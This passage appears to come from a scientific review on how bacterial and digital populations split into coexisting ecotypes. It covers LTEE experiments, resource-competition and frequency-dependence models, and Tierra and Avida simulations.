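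Yet SB had never turned up in Ara−2. When the researchers added a little SB to a mixture of L and S near their natural balance, it failed to invade. As with the wrinkly residents in standing tubes, the established types together kept out a newcomer that could have invaded either one alone. A mutation that produces SB therefore gives no advantage while both ecotypes are present, but it becomes valuable once L has gone. A lineage can gain new opportunities when a neighbour disappears, even if no new food or place becomes available.

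*Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* attributes the community's resistance to invasion by a third type to two linked trade-offs. Cells that grow fast on glucose must release more acetate, and they also take longer to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out. L grows faster on glucose, while S switches to acetate sooner, so a third type can establish itself only if it has an advantage in one of these trade-offs. On this view, if L were removed, a type very like it should evolve.

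SB fits that prediction only in part. When L and S from generation 6,500 grew together, S started growing almost at once after each transfer, while L took about two hours. SB also started slightly later than S, but it then lacked L's advantage on glucose and grew at nearly the same rate as S. SB gained its advantage after growth had slowed, which is also when S beats L. Its gene activity was also much closer to S's than to L's. Among clones from generation 40,000, SB resembled L more closely, doing better than S during rapid growth and worse afterwards.

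The cause of the change is still unknown. The SB clones all carried new mutations, as expected in a population with a high mutation rate, but no mutation was both common to all of them and absent from S. Either many different mutations can produce SB, or the cells inherit the change in some way other than through their DNA sequence. L showed no obvious diversification when grown alone, though a new type that formed ordinary colonies could have gone unnoticed.

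The experiment shows that S could enter another niche after thousands of generations as an acetate specialist. It does not show whether this restarted adaptation, because the researchers compared the types as they found them and did not track how fast either improved afterwards.

### Advantages that fade as a type spreads

In the knockout libraries, disabling the gene *pykF* gave the ancestor an advantage of about 12% per generation. Data from an earlier study, in which the mutant made up a sizeable part of the population, showed an advantage of only about 4%. One possible explanation is that the mutation helps more when it is rare. If so, even ordinary beneficial mutations might show some of the frequency dependence that lets L and S coexist.

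In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025), Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues tested this with five mutations that commonly spread in the first few thousand generations of the LTEE. They used strains with each mutation alone or any two together, on an otherwise ancestral genome. They marked competing strains with red or yellow fluorescent proteins, mixed them with one strain making up about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the cells, and measured how that share changed over two daily cycles.

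Fitness depended on frequency in about 80% of the pairs. In most of these, a type's advantage shrank as it became more common, but in two it grew. A's advantage over B also could not always be calculated by subtracting B's advantage over C from A's advantage over C, as is commonly assumed. In several sets of three strains, this calculation was off by around 20 percentage points per daily cycle. The choice of competitor therefore affects measured fitness even among strains that differ by only a few mutations.

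The advantage clearly changed sign in only two pairs, so that each type gained when rare and lost when common. One pair tested the effect of adding a mutation in the gene *spoT* to cells that already had a mutation affecting *glmUS*, and the other tested the effect of deleting the *rbs* genes from cells that already had the *spoT* mutation. If the advantage shrinks but doesn't change sign, the fitter type still takes over, but more slowly.

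Ascensao and colleagues propose a mechanism that produces the weaker kind of frequency dependence in almost any culture with a limited food supply. Suppose that a mutant and its ancestor eat the same food and differ only in growth rate. Over one daily cycle, the mutant's advantage is

*s* = *T* × (*r*<sub>mutant</sub> − *r*<sub>ancestor</sub>)

where *T* is the time until the food runs out and each *r* is a growth rate. The value of *s* is the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio of mutants to ancestors. Whichever type is in the majority eats most of the food, so it determines *T*. If the population grows a hundredfold each day, then

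*T* = ln(100) / *r*<sub>majority</sub> ≈ 4.6 / *r*<sub>majority</sub>

If the ancestor grows at a rate of 1.0 per hour and the mutant at 1.1, the food lasts 4.6 hours while the mutant is rare. Then *s* is 4.6 × 0.1, or about 0.46, and the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by 58% that day. Once the mutant is common, the food lasts about 4.2 hours, which cuts *s* to about 0.42 and the daily rise to 52%. The mutant's hourly advantage is the same, but it has less time to build up its lead before the food runs out.

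Changing the frequencies can lengthen or shorten *T* but can never make it negative. The sign of *s* therefore depends only on which type grows faster, and the slower type declines however rare it becomes. Competition for a single food can slow a takeover in this way but cannot sustain coexistence, which requires the rarer type to have some other benefit, such as the acetate that S obtains from L.

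With a constant advantage of 0.46, the mutant in this example would need about 20 days to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The shrinking advantage adds only about one day, or fewer than seven generations. But in simulations that used the measured frequency dependence, the delay before a mutant took over completely was typically hundreds of generations. This suggests that most of the frequency dependence in the real cultures came from something other than faster depletion of the food.

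Hourly measurements of the cultures give some support to both explanations. The ancestor and the *pykF* mutant both kept growing fast until about the eighth hour when the ancestor was in the majority, but growth began to slow about an hour earlier when the mutant was, as the model predicts. But the cells also affected one another in the first few hours, long before food was scarce. In some pairs, these early effects and the later ones cancelled out, so comparing the start and end of the day showed no frequency dependence. In the 2025 version of their paper, the researchers attributed a substantial part of the overall effect to competition for food. In their revised abstract of February 2026, which is also on the LTEE list, they dropped that claim and described a balance of opposing effects at different stages of growth.

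The two pairs that changed sign must interact in some way beyond competing for one food, but Ascensao and colleagues have not identified how. They suggest that such pairs may be common enough to explain why coexistence has arisen so often in the LTEE, provided that later mutations do not disrupt it, as they eventually did in Ara−1.

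## What mathematical models predict about diversification and continued adaptation

SB cells could invade a population of S, but not a mixture of S and L. Theorists study such cases with mathematical models because they can change one condition at a time, such as which foods are available, what a cell gives up to use a new food, or how fast its rivals improve. The models disagree about what happens to adaptation after a population splits, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

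### General improvements and changes of strategy

Good, Martis and Hallatschek (2018) analysed a model of strains that compete for substitutable resources, meaning that a cell can grow on any of them. Wong and Good (2026) describe and extend this model in *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations*. Each strain has a budget, *X*, which is the logarithm of its total uptake rate, and a strategy, α, which is how it divides that uptake among the resources. A general-fitness mutation raises *X* and leaves the strategy unchanged, for example by shutting down a pathway the cell doesn't need. A resource-strategy mutation changes α and may also change *X*.

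While a mutant is rare, its advantage over the residents is

*s*<sub>inv</sub> ≈ Δ*X* + Σ Δα<sub>*i*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here Δ is the difference between the mutant and its parent, and Σ sums the second term over all resources. The availability of resource *i*, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, is its share of the total supply minus its share of the residents' uptake, all divided by its share of the supply. It is positive for resources the residents underuse and negative for those they overuse. A change of strategy is therefore beneficial if it moves effort from overused resources to underused ones.

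Suppose two resources are equally plentiful, and the residents devote 40% of their uptake to the first and 60% to the second. The availability of the first is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 0.2, and that of the second is −0.2. A mutant with the opposite strategy, 60% and 40%, has an advantage of 0.2 × 0.2 + (−0.2) × (−0.2), or 8%. As it spreads, it uses up more of the first resource and leaves more of the second. When the two strains are equally common, they together devote half of their uptake to each resource, both availabilities are zero, and neither strain has an advantage.

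A general improvement in one strain shifts this balance, as in the simpler model of L and S. With two resources, the mutant's share of the population settles at

*f*\* ≈ *f*<sub>0</sub> + Δ*X*/*s*<sub>c</sub>, where *s*<sub>c</sub> = (Δα)² / [β(1 − β)]

In this formula, *f*<sub>0</sub> is the mutant's share when the budgets are equal, and β is the first resource's share of the supply. In the example, *s*<sub>c</sub> is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. A strain that gains a 3% lead in general fitness rises from 50% of the population to about 69%. With an 8% lead, it drives the other strain extinct, even though that strain's niche still exists. One large mutation or several small ones could produce such a lead. Strains with more distinct strategies can coexist despite a larger lead. At 30% and 70%, which are twice as far apart, the limit is 32%.

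The mutant's 8% advantage over its neighbours disappears as it spreads, so it is a single gain that does not lastingly speed up adaptation. Once both availabilities are zero, further changes of strategy bring no benefit unless they also raise *X*. General improvements continue, but the split does not make them larger or more frequent. The basic model also has no slowdown for the split to reverse, because every general-fitness mutation adds the same amount however fit the cell already is.

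With many resources, the number of unused niches has a large effect on the gains available. McEnany and Good (2024), in *Predicting the first steps of evolution in randomly assembled communities*, apply the same invasion formula to communities of many species. They find that the typical effect of a strategy mutation is proportional to

(1 − *F*) / √*F*

where *F* is the number of surviving species divided by the number of resources. If *F* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the typical effect becomes eight times smaller. The benefit of a general-fitness mutation does not depend on the community at all.

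McEnany and Good's model provides the clearest theoretical support for a restart. A lineage that moves from a crowded community into one with many unused niches should benefit more from changing its strategy, at least until those niches fill. In the model, about half of all strategy mutations remain beneficial in a crowded community if they carry no direct fitness penalty. If each one does carry a penalty, the supply of beneficial mutations falls steeply as niches fill. But the model covers only the first mutations in a newly assembled community, so the results do not show how long the larger gains would last.

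### Rivals that keep improving

The 2018 analysis assumed that the population settles into balance before the next mutation appears. Wong and Good examine populations so large that many beneficial mutations spread at once. In a simulation with a billion cells, many strains were present at any time, but most cells followed one of a few strategies. These strategies lasted for thousands of generations, much longer than the individual strains that used them.

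The residents keep improving, so few new strategies succeed. If a mutant starts with an advantage of 2%, and the residents improve by 2% before it becomes common, the advantage is gone. To succeed, the mutant must come from an unusually fit cell or quickly gain further beneficial mutations. In another set of simulations, where the descendants of the fittest cells took about 1,000 generations to become the majority, a strategy mutation with an advantage of less than about 0.1% was barely more likely to spread than one with no effect.

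Even successful newcomers tended to end up in the minority, usually settling below 50% where the balance formula predicted equal shares. A mutation with a large ecological advantage can spread even if it arises in a cell whose general fitness is below that of the best residents. As the newcomer becomes common, its ecological advantage fades but its deficit in general fitness remains. Being there first therefore makes residents more likely to win in the long run.

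This implies that a population should be easier to split once its general adaptation has slowed, because a newcomer then has more time to spread before the residents catch up. Ara−3 fits this, since using citrate became worthwhile only after adaptation to glucose had slowed. The LTEE's clades fit less well because they lasted much longer than the model predicts. In the model, mutants from the majority type repeatedly replace the minority ecotype, about as often as one set of strains replaces another. Wong and Good left diminishing returns out of their main model and expect that including them would make an existing pair of ecotypes more stable.

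Frequency dependence can also hold back improvements after a mutant has begun to spread. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities*, consider a mutant that closely resembles its parent and lives among many other species. The effects of all those species on the contest between mutant and parent reduce to one number, η:

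advantage of the mutant = *s*<sub>inv</sub> − η*f*

where *f* is the mutant's share of the combined mutant and parent population. Again, the two types settle where the advantage is zero, here at a share of *s*<sub>inv</sub>/η. If *s*<sub>inv</sub> is larger than η, the mutant takes over. Unlike the faster depletion of a shared food, this effect can reverse a mutant's advantage and keep both types alive.

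Li and colleagues find that mutations are much less likely to take over when *s*<sub>inv</sub> is positive but below about half of η. Such a mutant stalls while it is less common than its parent, so random fluctuations are more likely to eliminate it. The effect is stronger in larger populations and in communities with more open niches. Open niches can therefore make it harder for an ordinary improvement to spread to every member of a species. This does not necessarily slow adaptation, because the improved type may survive alongside its parent for a long time. The model includes only one mutation at a time, so it leaves out the competition between simultaneous mutations that Wong and Good found so important.

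A niche can also stay empty because too few newcomers arrive. *Diversification under Global Competition* (2026) models a population that mutations spread along a continuous range of traits. Individuals with similar traits compete most strongly, but all share a limited total supply. A new group must exceed a threshold size to establish itself, and competition with the whole population makes this harder. A large group could therefore persist in a niche that a few newcomers cannot enter. As a result, diversification can stop while niches remain unused.

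### Two niches from one sugar

To explain how one sugar could support both L and S, *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* simulates the two trade-offs that help them keep out a third type. Researchers had already measured both in another strain of *E. coli*. Fast growth releases acetate because it relies on fermentation, which needs less protein than respiration to produce the same energy. It also delays the switch to acetate, because the cells must then reverse part of their metabolism. If λ is the growth rate on glucose, the limits are

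acetate released ≥ *a*(λ − λ<sub>0</sub>), when λ is above λ<sub>0</sub>

delay before growing on acetate ≥ *b* / (λ<sub>c</sub> − λ)

Below the rate λ<sub>0</sub>, cells don't need to release any acetate. As growth approaches λ<sub>c</sub>, the delay becomes so long that switching is impossible. With invented values of 0.5 for *b* and 1.1 per hour for λ<sub>c</sub>, a cell growing at 0.9 per hour has a delay of at least 2.5 hours. Increasing its growth rate by 11%, to 1.0 per hour, doubles that minimum to five hours.

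In simulations of two strains under the LTEE's daily hundredfold dilution, one strain always displaced the other when both grew too slowly to release acetate. At faster growth rates the two often coexisted, because the faster strain had the advantage on glucose and the slower one had it on acetate. Early selection in the LTEE favoured faster growth, so adaptation to glucose should itself create the acetate niche.

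They then added a third strain, and one of the three always died out. Each time, they replaced the lost strain with one whose growth rate they chose at random. They ran the simulation 10,000 times from different starting points, each for 50,000 simulated days, or about 330,000 generations at the LTEE's pace. The runs converged on the same pair of growth rates, one close to λ<sub>c</sub> and the other somewhat above λ<sub>0</sub>. After that, only strains almost identical to the residents could invade.

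This model predicts stasis because it assumes that every strain already performs as well as the two trade-offs allow. A strain can then change only by moving along those limits, and once the best pair is present, no further change is an advantage. L and S, however, kept evolving. Real cells may perform well below those limits or improve in ways unrelated to either trade-off.

Experiments with the real L and S strains supported the proposed cause of coexistence. The researchers continued the daily transfers of stable mixtures in modified media. When they added a large amount of acetate, S no longer depended on L to supply it, and L died out. When they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the cells release no acetate, L grew more slowly than S and also died out.

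Fast-growing cells also survive starvation less well, but *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* argues that this trade-off alone could not keep both types in the population, because a single strain with the best compromise between growth and survival would take over. Coexistence requires one type to create a niche that it cannot fill well itself.

The daily cycle also gives the two types separate times to grow. In *Beware batch culture*, Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues (2017) tested whether this was necessary by simulating digital organisms. Each organism's genome encoded pumps and enzymes that determined which substances it took in, converted and released. Mutations could change, duplicate or delete genes, so new by-products and ways of feeding could evolve without the researchers specifying them.

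Rocabert and colleagues simulated 12 populations in each of two environments for an estimated 50,000 generations. In the periodic environment, they regularly removed all substances outside the cells and supplied fresh food. In the continuous environment, they supplied food at a constant rate. Five of the 12 periodic populations ended with two ecotypes that had separated long before, one living on the supplied food and the other on its by-products. None of the continuous populations did. Cross-feeding appeared there too, but fitter mutants kept taking over the whole population.

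Stable coexistence also required a regular cycle. When fresh food arrived at random intervals, the population's last common ancestor had lived, on average, only 2% of the run earlier, compared with 14% under regular cycles. Completely mixing the organisms at every step produced stable ecotypes in all the populations with regular cycles, so local crowding was not the cause of coexistence.

Rocabert and colleagues then moved the five divided populations to the continuous environment. Both ecotypes survived in 6% of trials when the move came soon after the split, and in 50% when it came after they had evolved apart for a long time. The by-product feeders usually died out because the other ecotype evolved to release fewer substances. In one population, they disappeared in every trial where the other ecotype stopped making something they ate. A lineage that depends on a neighbour for its niche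 can thus lose that niche when the neighbour adapts.

In the periodic environment, beneficial mutations spread separately within each ecotype, as they do in the LTEE's clades. This doesn't show that the split accelerated adaptation. The score that determined which organisms could divide had an average of the same order of magnitude in both environments, although only the periodic one maintained separate ecotypes. However, the score was limited because organisms died if they accumulated too much of any substance.

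These results seem to conflict with laboratory work on chemostats, vessels with a constant inflow of food. *Stochastic trade-offs and the emergence of diversification in E. coli evolution experiments* (Corral López, Suweis and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which six of 12 chemostat populations evolved types that coexisted for up to 1,750 generations. Rocabert and colleagues argue that such experiments are too short to show whether coexistence would last.

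### Glucose and acetate together

Another body of theory, called adaptive dynamics, explains how a population first splits. It usually assumes that evolution proceeds in small steps, each favouring slightly fitter mutants. Because the population changes its own environment, these steps can lead to an intermediate trait that, once everyone has it, is less fit than similar traits on either side. Mutants with those traits then spread and the population divides, a process called evolutionary branching.

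Whether a population splits into specialists depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose two foods are equally available and a specialist takes up one at a rate of 1 and the other not at all. A generalist that takes up each at 0.6 has a total rate of 1.2, higher than the specialist's 1, so specialists cannot displace it. If it takes up each at only 0.4, its total is 0.8, and a pair of specialists will replace it. Corral López and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely measure the trade-off curve and often choose it with little justification. With a fixed curve, the standard model predicts that either every population will split or none will.

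Real populations vary more than that. Corral López and colleagues cite an experiment with both glucose and acetate in which five of 12 *E. coli* populations had clearly split after 1,000 generations. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* reports an experiment with the same two foods in which every population evolved colonies of different sizes. To account for such variation, Corral López and colleagues let the trade-off vary randomly around an average curve, since mutations also affect traits that the model leaves out. Only some simulated populations then split, and they did so at different times. Experimental data are too scarce to tell whether this explanation is better than others, such as differences in the supply of mutations.

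Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, traced the mutations behind three such splits. The populations descended from the LTEE's ancestor and grew on glucose and acetate for 183 days, or about 1,230 generations. Each split into a "slow switcher" and a "fast switcher". The slow switcher grows faster on glucose but takes longer than the fast switcher to switch to acetate. The researchers sequenced two of each type from every population, along with whole-population samples from 16 different times.

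The mutations spread in a similar order in all three populations. First, mutations in the gene *spoT* and deletions in the *rbs* genes became common in the slow switchers, reaching more than 65% of each population by generation 342. These cells probably left more acetate unused late in the day. The first mutations associated with fast switchers spread next, many of them in or near genes for acetate or glucose metabolism. After the fast switchers were fairly common, at least five different mutations in the gene *nadR* appeared in each population, and every slow switcher that the researchers sequenced carried one. In two populations, a second set of mutations then spread among the fast switchers.

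This alternation suggests that each ecotype's evolution gave the other a new opportunity to adapt. Herron and Doebeli could not rule out that the pattern came from competition between unrelated beneficial mutations, and three populations are too few for many statistical tests. But earlier experiments had shown that each ecotype does better when rare, at least in two of the populations. One successful mutation also spread quickly among the fast switchers and then, as frequency dependence predicts, levelled off even though no new mutation had appeared to stop it.

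The fast switchers also carried more mutations, six to ten each, while the slow switchers, which remained more like the ancestor, usually carried fewer. This would be expected if the new niche offered more improvements, but Herron and Doebeli did not measure how much fitness each mutation added. The founders were also new to this mixture of foods, so the splits occurred during the initial burst of adaptation, not after a slowdown.

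Removing one ecotype can reverse part of the divergence. *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement* reports that slow and fast switchers became more alike when each evolved without the other, and diverged again when they were reunited. Some of their evolution was therefore a response to each other rather than steady progress towards the best use of each food.

In 2008 Spencer and colleagues reported that prior adaptation made diversification more likely in an *E. coli* lineage. Adaptive dynamics may explain this, since a population must evolve to the branching point before it can split. The acetate model gives a more specific explanation, that cells release acetate only after evolving to grow fast enough. Buckling and colleagues found that prior adaptation made diversification less likely in *P. fluorescens*. The two findings are compatible if adaptation to one niche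 can either create other niches or make cells less able to use them. A slowdown in adaptation is therefore not enough to predict whether a population is ready to diversify.

### Evolution that never settles

Some models produce continual change without continual improvement. In *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, Mahadevan and Fisher (2024) simulated communities in which strains compete for many resources and new strains arrive one at a time. After each arrival, they let the community settle and removed any strain that had died out.

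The outcome depended on whether interactions were reciprocal. In the reciprocal version of the model, a strain's growth on each resource is proportional to how much of that resource it consumes, with the same ratio for all strains. In the non-reciprocal version, strains differ in how efficiently they turn resources into growth, so one strain may harm another a lot and be harmed little in return.

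When interactions are reciprocal, every successful invasion raises a single mathematical quantity. Successful invaders become increasingly rare because each must raise it further. No such quantity exists without reciprocity. In a simulation of this non-reciprocal case with 50 resources, the community settled at about ten strains. New strains kept replacing old ones, and the chance that a random strain could invade eventually stopped falling. Mahadevan and Fisher call this a "Red Queen" phase, after an established name for evolutionary arms races.

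Such replacement need not bring progress, as with the yeast strain that beat its predecessor but lost to the ancestor. In the model, strains that have died out often regain the ability to invade once their neighbours have changed, though the communities do not follow neat cycles. General fitness, defined in this model as how well a strain would grow alone on the supplied resources, rises at first and then levels off. Replacement continues because each new strain exploits the current weaknesses of the others.

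Mutations can therefore keep succeeding without any increase in fitness relative to the ancestor. But endless turnover cannot fully explain the steady accumulation of mutations in the LTEE, because fitness there was still rising after generation 40,000.

The turnover is also steady only in a limited sense, because Mahadevan and Fisher measure time in successful invasions, not generations. In the 50-resource simulation, the chance that a random new strain could invade levelled off at about one in 10<sup>400</sup>. They attribute this very low figure to the bell-shaped distribution from which they drew the strains' traits, and the chance can be much higher in their simpler models. They also studied only new strains that differed substantially from their parents, so the results may not apply to small mutations.

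A lack of reciprocity does not always produce steady turnover. In a related model where strains affect one another directly rather than through resources, slightly nonreciprocal interactions led to what Mahadevan and Fisher call an "oligarch" phase, in which a few strains came to make up much of the community and evolution kept slowing down.

### What decides between a restart, turnover and stasis

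| Model | Prediction | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| McEnany and Good | Larger gains from new strategies where many niches are open, shrinking as they fill | The benefit of a new strategy depends on how underused the resources are |
| Wong and Good | General improvement continues with no burst after a split | General-fitness mutations are equally useful in every niche |
| *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution* | Stasis once the best pair has evolved | All strains are already at the limits set by two trade-offs |
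| Mahadevan and Fisher, non-reciprocal resource model | Steady turnover while general fitness levels off | Strains differ in how efficiently they turn resources into growth |
| Mahadevan and Fisher, reciprocal resource model | Successful invasions become ever rarer | All strains turn resources into growth with the same efficiency |

None of these models predicts a lasting restart of general improvement. A change of niche could cause one only if it also changed which later mutations were useful, so that large improvements its parents had used up became available to the newcomer again. Wong and Good mention that a new strategy might alter the supply of later mutations in this way, but leave the question to future work. The knockout libraries from Ara−2 provide more direct evidence than any of the models, since they showed that S had larger benefits available than L when the two grew together.

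The two-resource model implies a limit on such a restart. In the earlier example, either strain eliminates the other once it leads by 8% in general fitness. If the newcomer gained 1% more general fitness than its parent strain every thousand generations, it would take over after about 8,000 generations. A strong restart could end the coexistence that began with the new niche, unless most of the gains helped only on the new resource or the two strategies were very different.

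Frozen samples would let researchers distinguish a restart of adaptation from endless turnover. If there is only turnover, the descendants' fitness advantage over the ancestor should stay about the same after a split instead of growing faster, and some extinct strains should be able to invade the later community if revived.

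## Niches among digital organisms: experiments with self-copying programs

In digital evolution, the organisms are computer programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. Copying errors make some offspring differ from their parents, and space is limited, so programs that copy themselves faster displace the rest. Researchers can save every genome, which gives them a far more complete record than the LTEE's frozen samples, and they can switch mutation off or rerun a population from any point. In the first well-known system, Tierra, programs compete for memory and processor time. In its successor, Avida, they can also earn extra processor time by performing tasks the researchers chose.

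### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory that held 60,000. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. About one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and other bits flipped at random throughout the memory. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that made many errors.

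Ray gave this ancestor no ability except copying itself, yet parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit could produce one. Programs found sections of code by searching for short marker patterns, and this mutation turned the marker for the copying code into the marker for the program's end. The mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the copying code. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so a short program could copy itself by running the copying code of a full-length neighbour.

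The resident programs had created this niche, much as the first *Pseudomonas* cells create one in a standing tube. Parasites did well while hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach, so they made errors and were soon deleted, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles.

Parasites also gave the other programs something new to adapt to. Some hosts with 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, driving the parasites extinct. Some later programs could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and 27-instruction cheats then exploited this cooperation.

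Ray also tested how a parasite affected diversity. He put hosts of 20 different lengths together, and after 30 million instructions only eight lengths remained. When he added one type of parasite to the same mixture, 15 host lengths remained after 35 million instructions. He describes only one run of each kind.

These experiments don't show whether adaptation sped up, because Ray mostly tracked the length of the programs and not how much faster they reproduced. In long runs where length itself gave no advantage, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. According to *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007), program length in Tierra grew in bursts but eventually levelled off for longer and longer periods,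 which one researcher attributed to an environment with too little variety. Parasitism opened several niches in Tierra but did not keep opening new ones indefinitely.

### Nine resources in Avida

Avida's programs can earn processor time by performing nine logic functions on numbers they receive. The programming language contains only one logic operation, NAND, whose result is false only when both inputs are true, so programs must build the other functions from it. NOT, which reverses its input, needs one NAND operation. The hardest function, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal and needs at least five NAND operations in a sequence of about 19 coordinated instructions.

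When the reward for a task doesn't depend on how many programs perform it, one type that performs all or most of the tasks usually takes over. In 2002, Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria presented a version of Avida in which each task drew on its own limited resource. The reward for a task therefore fell as more programs performed it, and populations evolved into stable communities of several types.

In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used this design to test how resource supply affects diversity. They kept the population at 3,000 programs and supplied nine resources, one for each task, at equal rates. Between experiments, they varied the rate from about 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, Avida's unit of time, in which each program executes an average of 30 instructions. They ran 25 populations at each rate, all starting from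 a program that could copy itself but performed none of the tasks. The virtual environment was thoroughly mixed, so it had no separate habitats.

At the lowest supply rates, performing a task used more energy than it returned, and the dominant type lived on the basic energy that every program received. At the highest rates, the simplest tasks yielded enough energy to support the whole population. Rare types no longer gained much by using a neglected resource, and the fastest-copying specialist took over. At intermediate rates, several types coexisted, up to six in a single run. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* reports a later simulation in which the number of types did not fall when resources were scarce, so the result at low supply probably depends on details such as how much energy a task uses.

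Chow and colleagues examined one six-type community in detail. One type used a single resource, while another used five. With mutation switched off, each type could invade when rare, and the community soon returned to its former balance. Researchers use the same test on bacterial ecotypes, and it gave the same kind of result in these digital organisms, which have no chemistry. Unlike L and S, which depend partly on cross-feeding, these types coexisted because each used at least one resource more than any other type did.

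The average number of types rose at first and then approached a plateau, and occasionally a newcomer displaced two established types at once. The lasting branches formed early, as they did in another digital experiment, *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation* (2004). So the populations, like those in the *Pseudomonas* tubes, diversified before their adaptation had time to slow. Each branch in the six-type community accumulated genetic changes at a fairly constant rate, but, as in the LTEE, that rate does not show how fast the branches were adapting.

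Change can continue long after the niches have filled. *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* (Olson, 2013) describes Avida communities that evolved for 500,000 updates, or roughly 60,000 generations, normally more than enough to reach a stable state. After another 500,000 updates, the types present were very different. This resembles the turnover in Mahadevan and Fisher's model.

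### Whether limited resources help complex tasks evolve

Researchers can use EQU as a clear test of whether niches help a population make a difficult advance. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when simpler tasks were also rewarded. None did when EQU was the only rewarded task, so a large reward was not enough without smaller ones along the way.

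Those populations had unlimited resources. Researchers later ran 200 populations under similar conditions and another 200 with limited resources, each for 100,000 updates (typically about 27,500 generations). EQU evolved in 67 of the 200 populations with unlimited resources and in 167 of the 200 with limited resources.

The reward rule helps to explain the difference. Performing a task multiplied a program's speed by

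2<sup>*VA*</sup>

where *V* is the task's difficulty, from 1 to 5, and *A* is the amount of its resource that the program obtains, up to one unit. With unlimited resources, *A* is always 1, so a program that loses even the simplest task runs at half its former speed. If many programs already use that task's resource, *A* may be only 0.25. Losing the task then reduces speed by just 16%, because 2<sup>0.25</sup> is about 1.19. The first program to perform EQU still finds its resource untouched and becomes 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times faster.

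Limited resources made it less harmful for a program to give up a crowded niche for an empty one. All 167 mutations that first produced EQU in the limited environment were beneficial there. With unlimited resources, 41 of them would have been harmful and nine would have made no difference, usually because the program lost other tasks when it gained EQU.

Diversity was highest when about 10 units of each resource arrived per update, but EQU evolved most often at 100 units. By a slightly broader count, which included any program in the final population, EQU was present in 141 of 200 populations at 10 units, 152 at 30, 171 at 100 and 152 at 300. The typical program performed two tasks at 10 units and six at 100. EQU is built from parts of simpler tasks, so specialists that performed few tasks had fewer parts to build it from.

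To test this explanation, the researchers rewarded each program for at most three tasks. EQU evolved in 131 of 200 populations at 100 units, slightly more than the 122 at 10 units, but in only 17 with unlimited resources. Limited resources still helped when every program had to specialise, but they helped most when programs could also accumulate several skills.

This is good evidence that several niches can make a large improvement more likely. But these populations began with a program that could only copy itself, and resources were limited from the first update. To test for a restart, researchers would have to let populations reach a plateau with unlimited resources, then limit the resources in some of them and compare how fast fitness rose in each group.

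Parasites can also push populations towards complex tasks. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave Avida hosts no extra reward for harder tasks. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same task, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. The parasites often performed four or five tasks, so they could still infect hosts that returned to an old one. To escape, hosts had to perform new tasks, most of which were more complex.

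When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts' tasks became simpler again, so performing complex tasks had been a defence against them rather than a lasting improvement in how well the hosts reproduced. Complexity also levelled off, though at a higher level with parasites than without. Hosts became most complex only when the parasites could evolve in response to them, and less complex when the researchers held the mix of parasites constant or replayed its changes from an earlier run.

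Mutations that switched a host from one task to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had coevolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The parasites had made it easier for hosts to change niches, as a virus may have done for Knope and colleagues' *P. fluorescens*.

### What a fixed list of tasks leaves out

Avida's designers chose which tasks would earn rewards, and so limited the niches that resources could provide. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* notes that in a single Avida niche, complexity rises and then levels off at a maximum set by the niche. Adding eight more niches raises the total complexity a community can reach, but the list of rewarded tasks is still finite. Programs can perform tasks or exploit one another in ways their designers didn't expect, but they can't add a new rewarded task. Ray's parasites had more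 freedom because Tierra had no such list, although their niche still depended on his decision to let programs run one another's code.

Even with a fixed list, a plateau in a short run is weak evidence that a population has reached its final limit. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues argue that limits projected from early evolution underestimate what a population can still achieve, as the limit fitted to early LTEE data did.

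Programs in both systems also vary by random error. Most mutations in the experiments of Chow and colleagues were harmful, and many left a program unable to reproduce. An AI agent that copies itself might notice an unused resource and work out how to exploit it, but a program's descendants can acquire the right instructions only by chance, through steps that each survive competition. The waiting times in Avida are therefore weak evidence of how long a lineage that could plan would take to enter a new niche.

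*Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) acknowledges that biologists also disagree about how far results from programs apply to living species. The case for applying them is strongest for the general mechanism. Bacteria and programs share no biochemistry, yet both split into coexisting types when rare types gain from resources that others neglect. Numbers such as the maximum of six types do not generalize, because they depend on the nine tasks, the population size and the rewards.

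### Neural-network agents with no set objective

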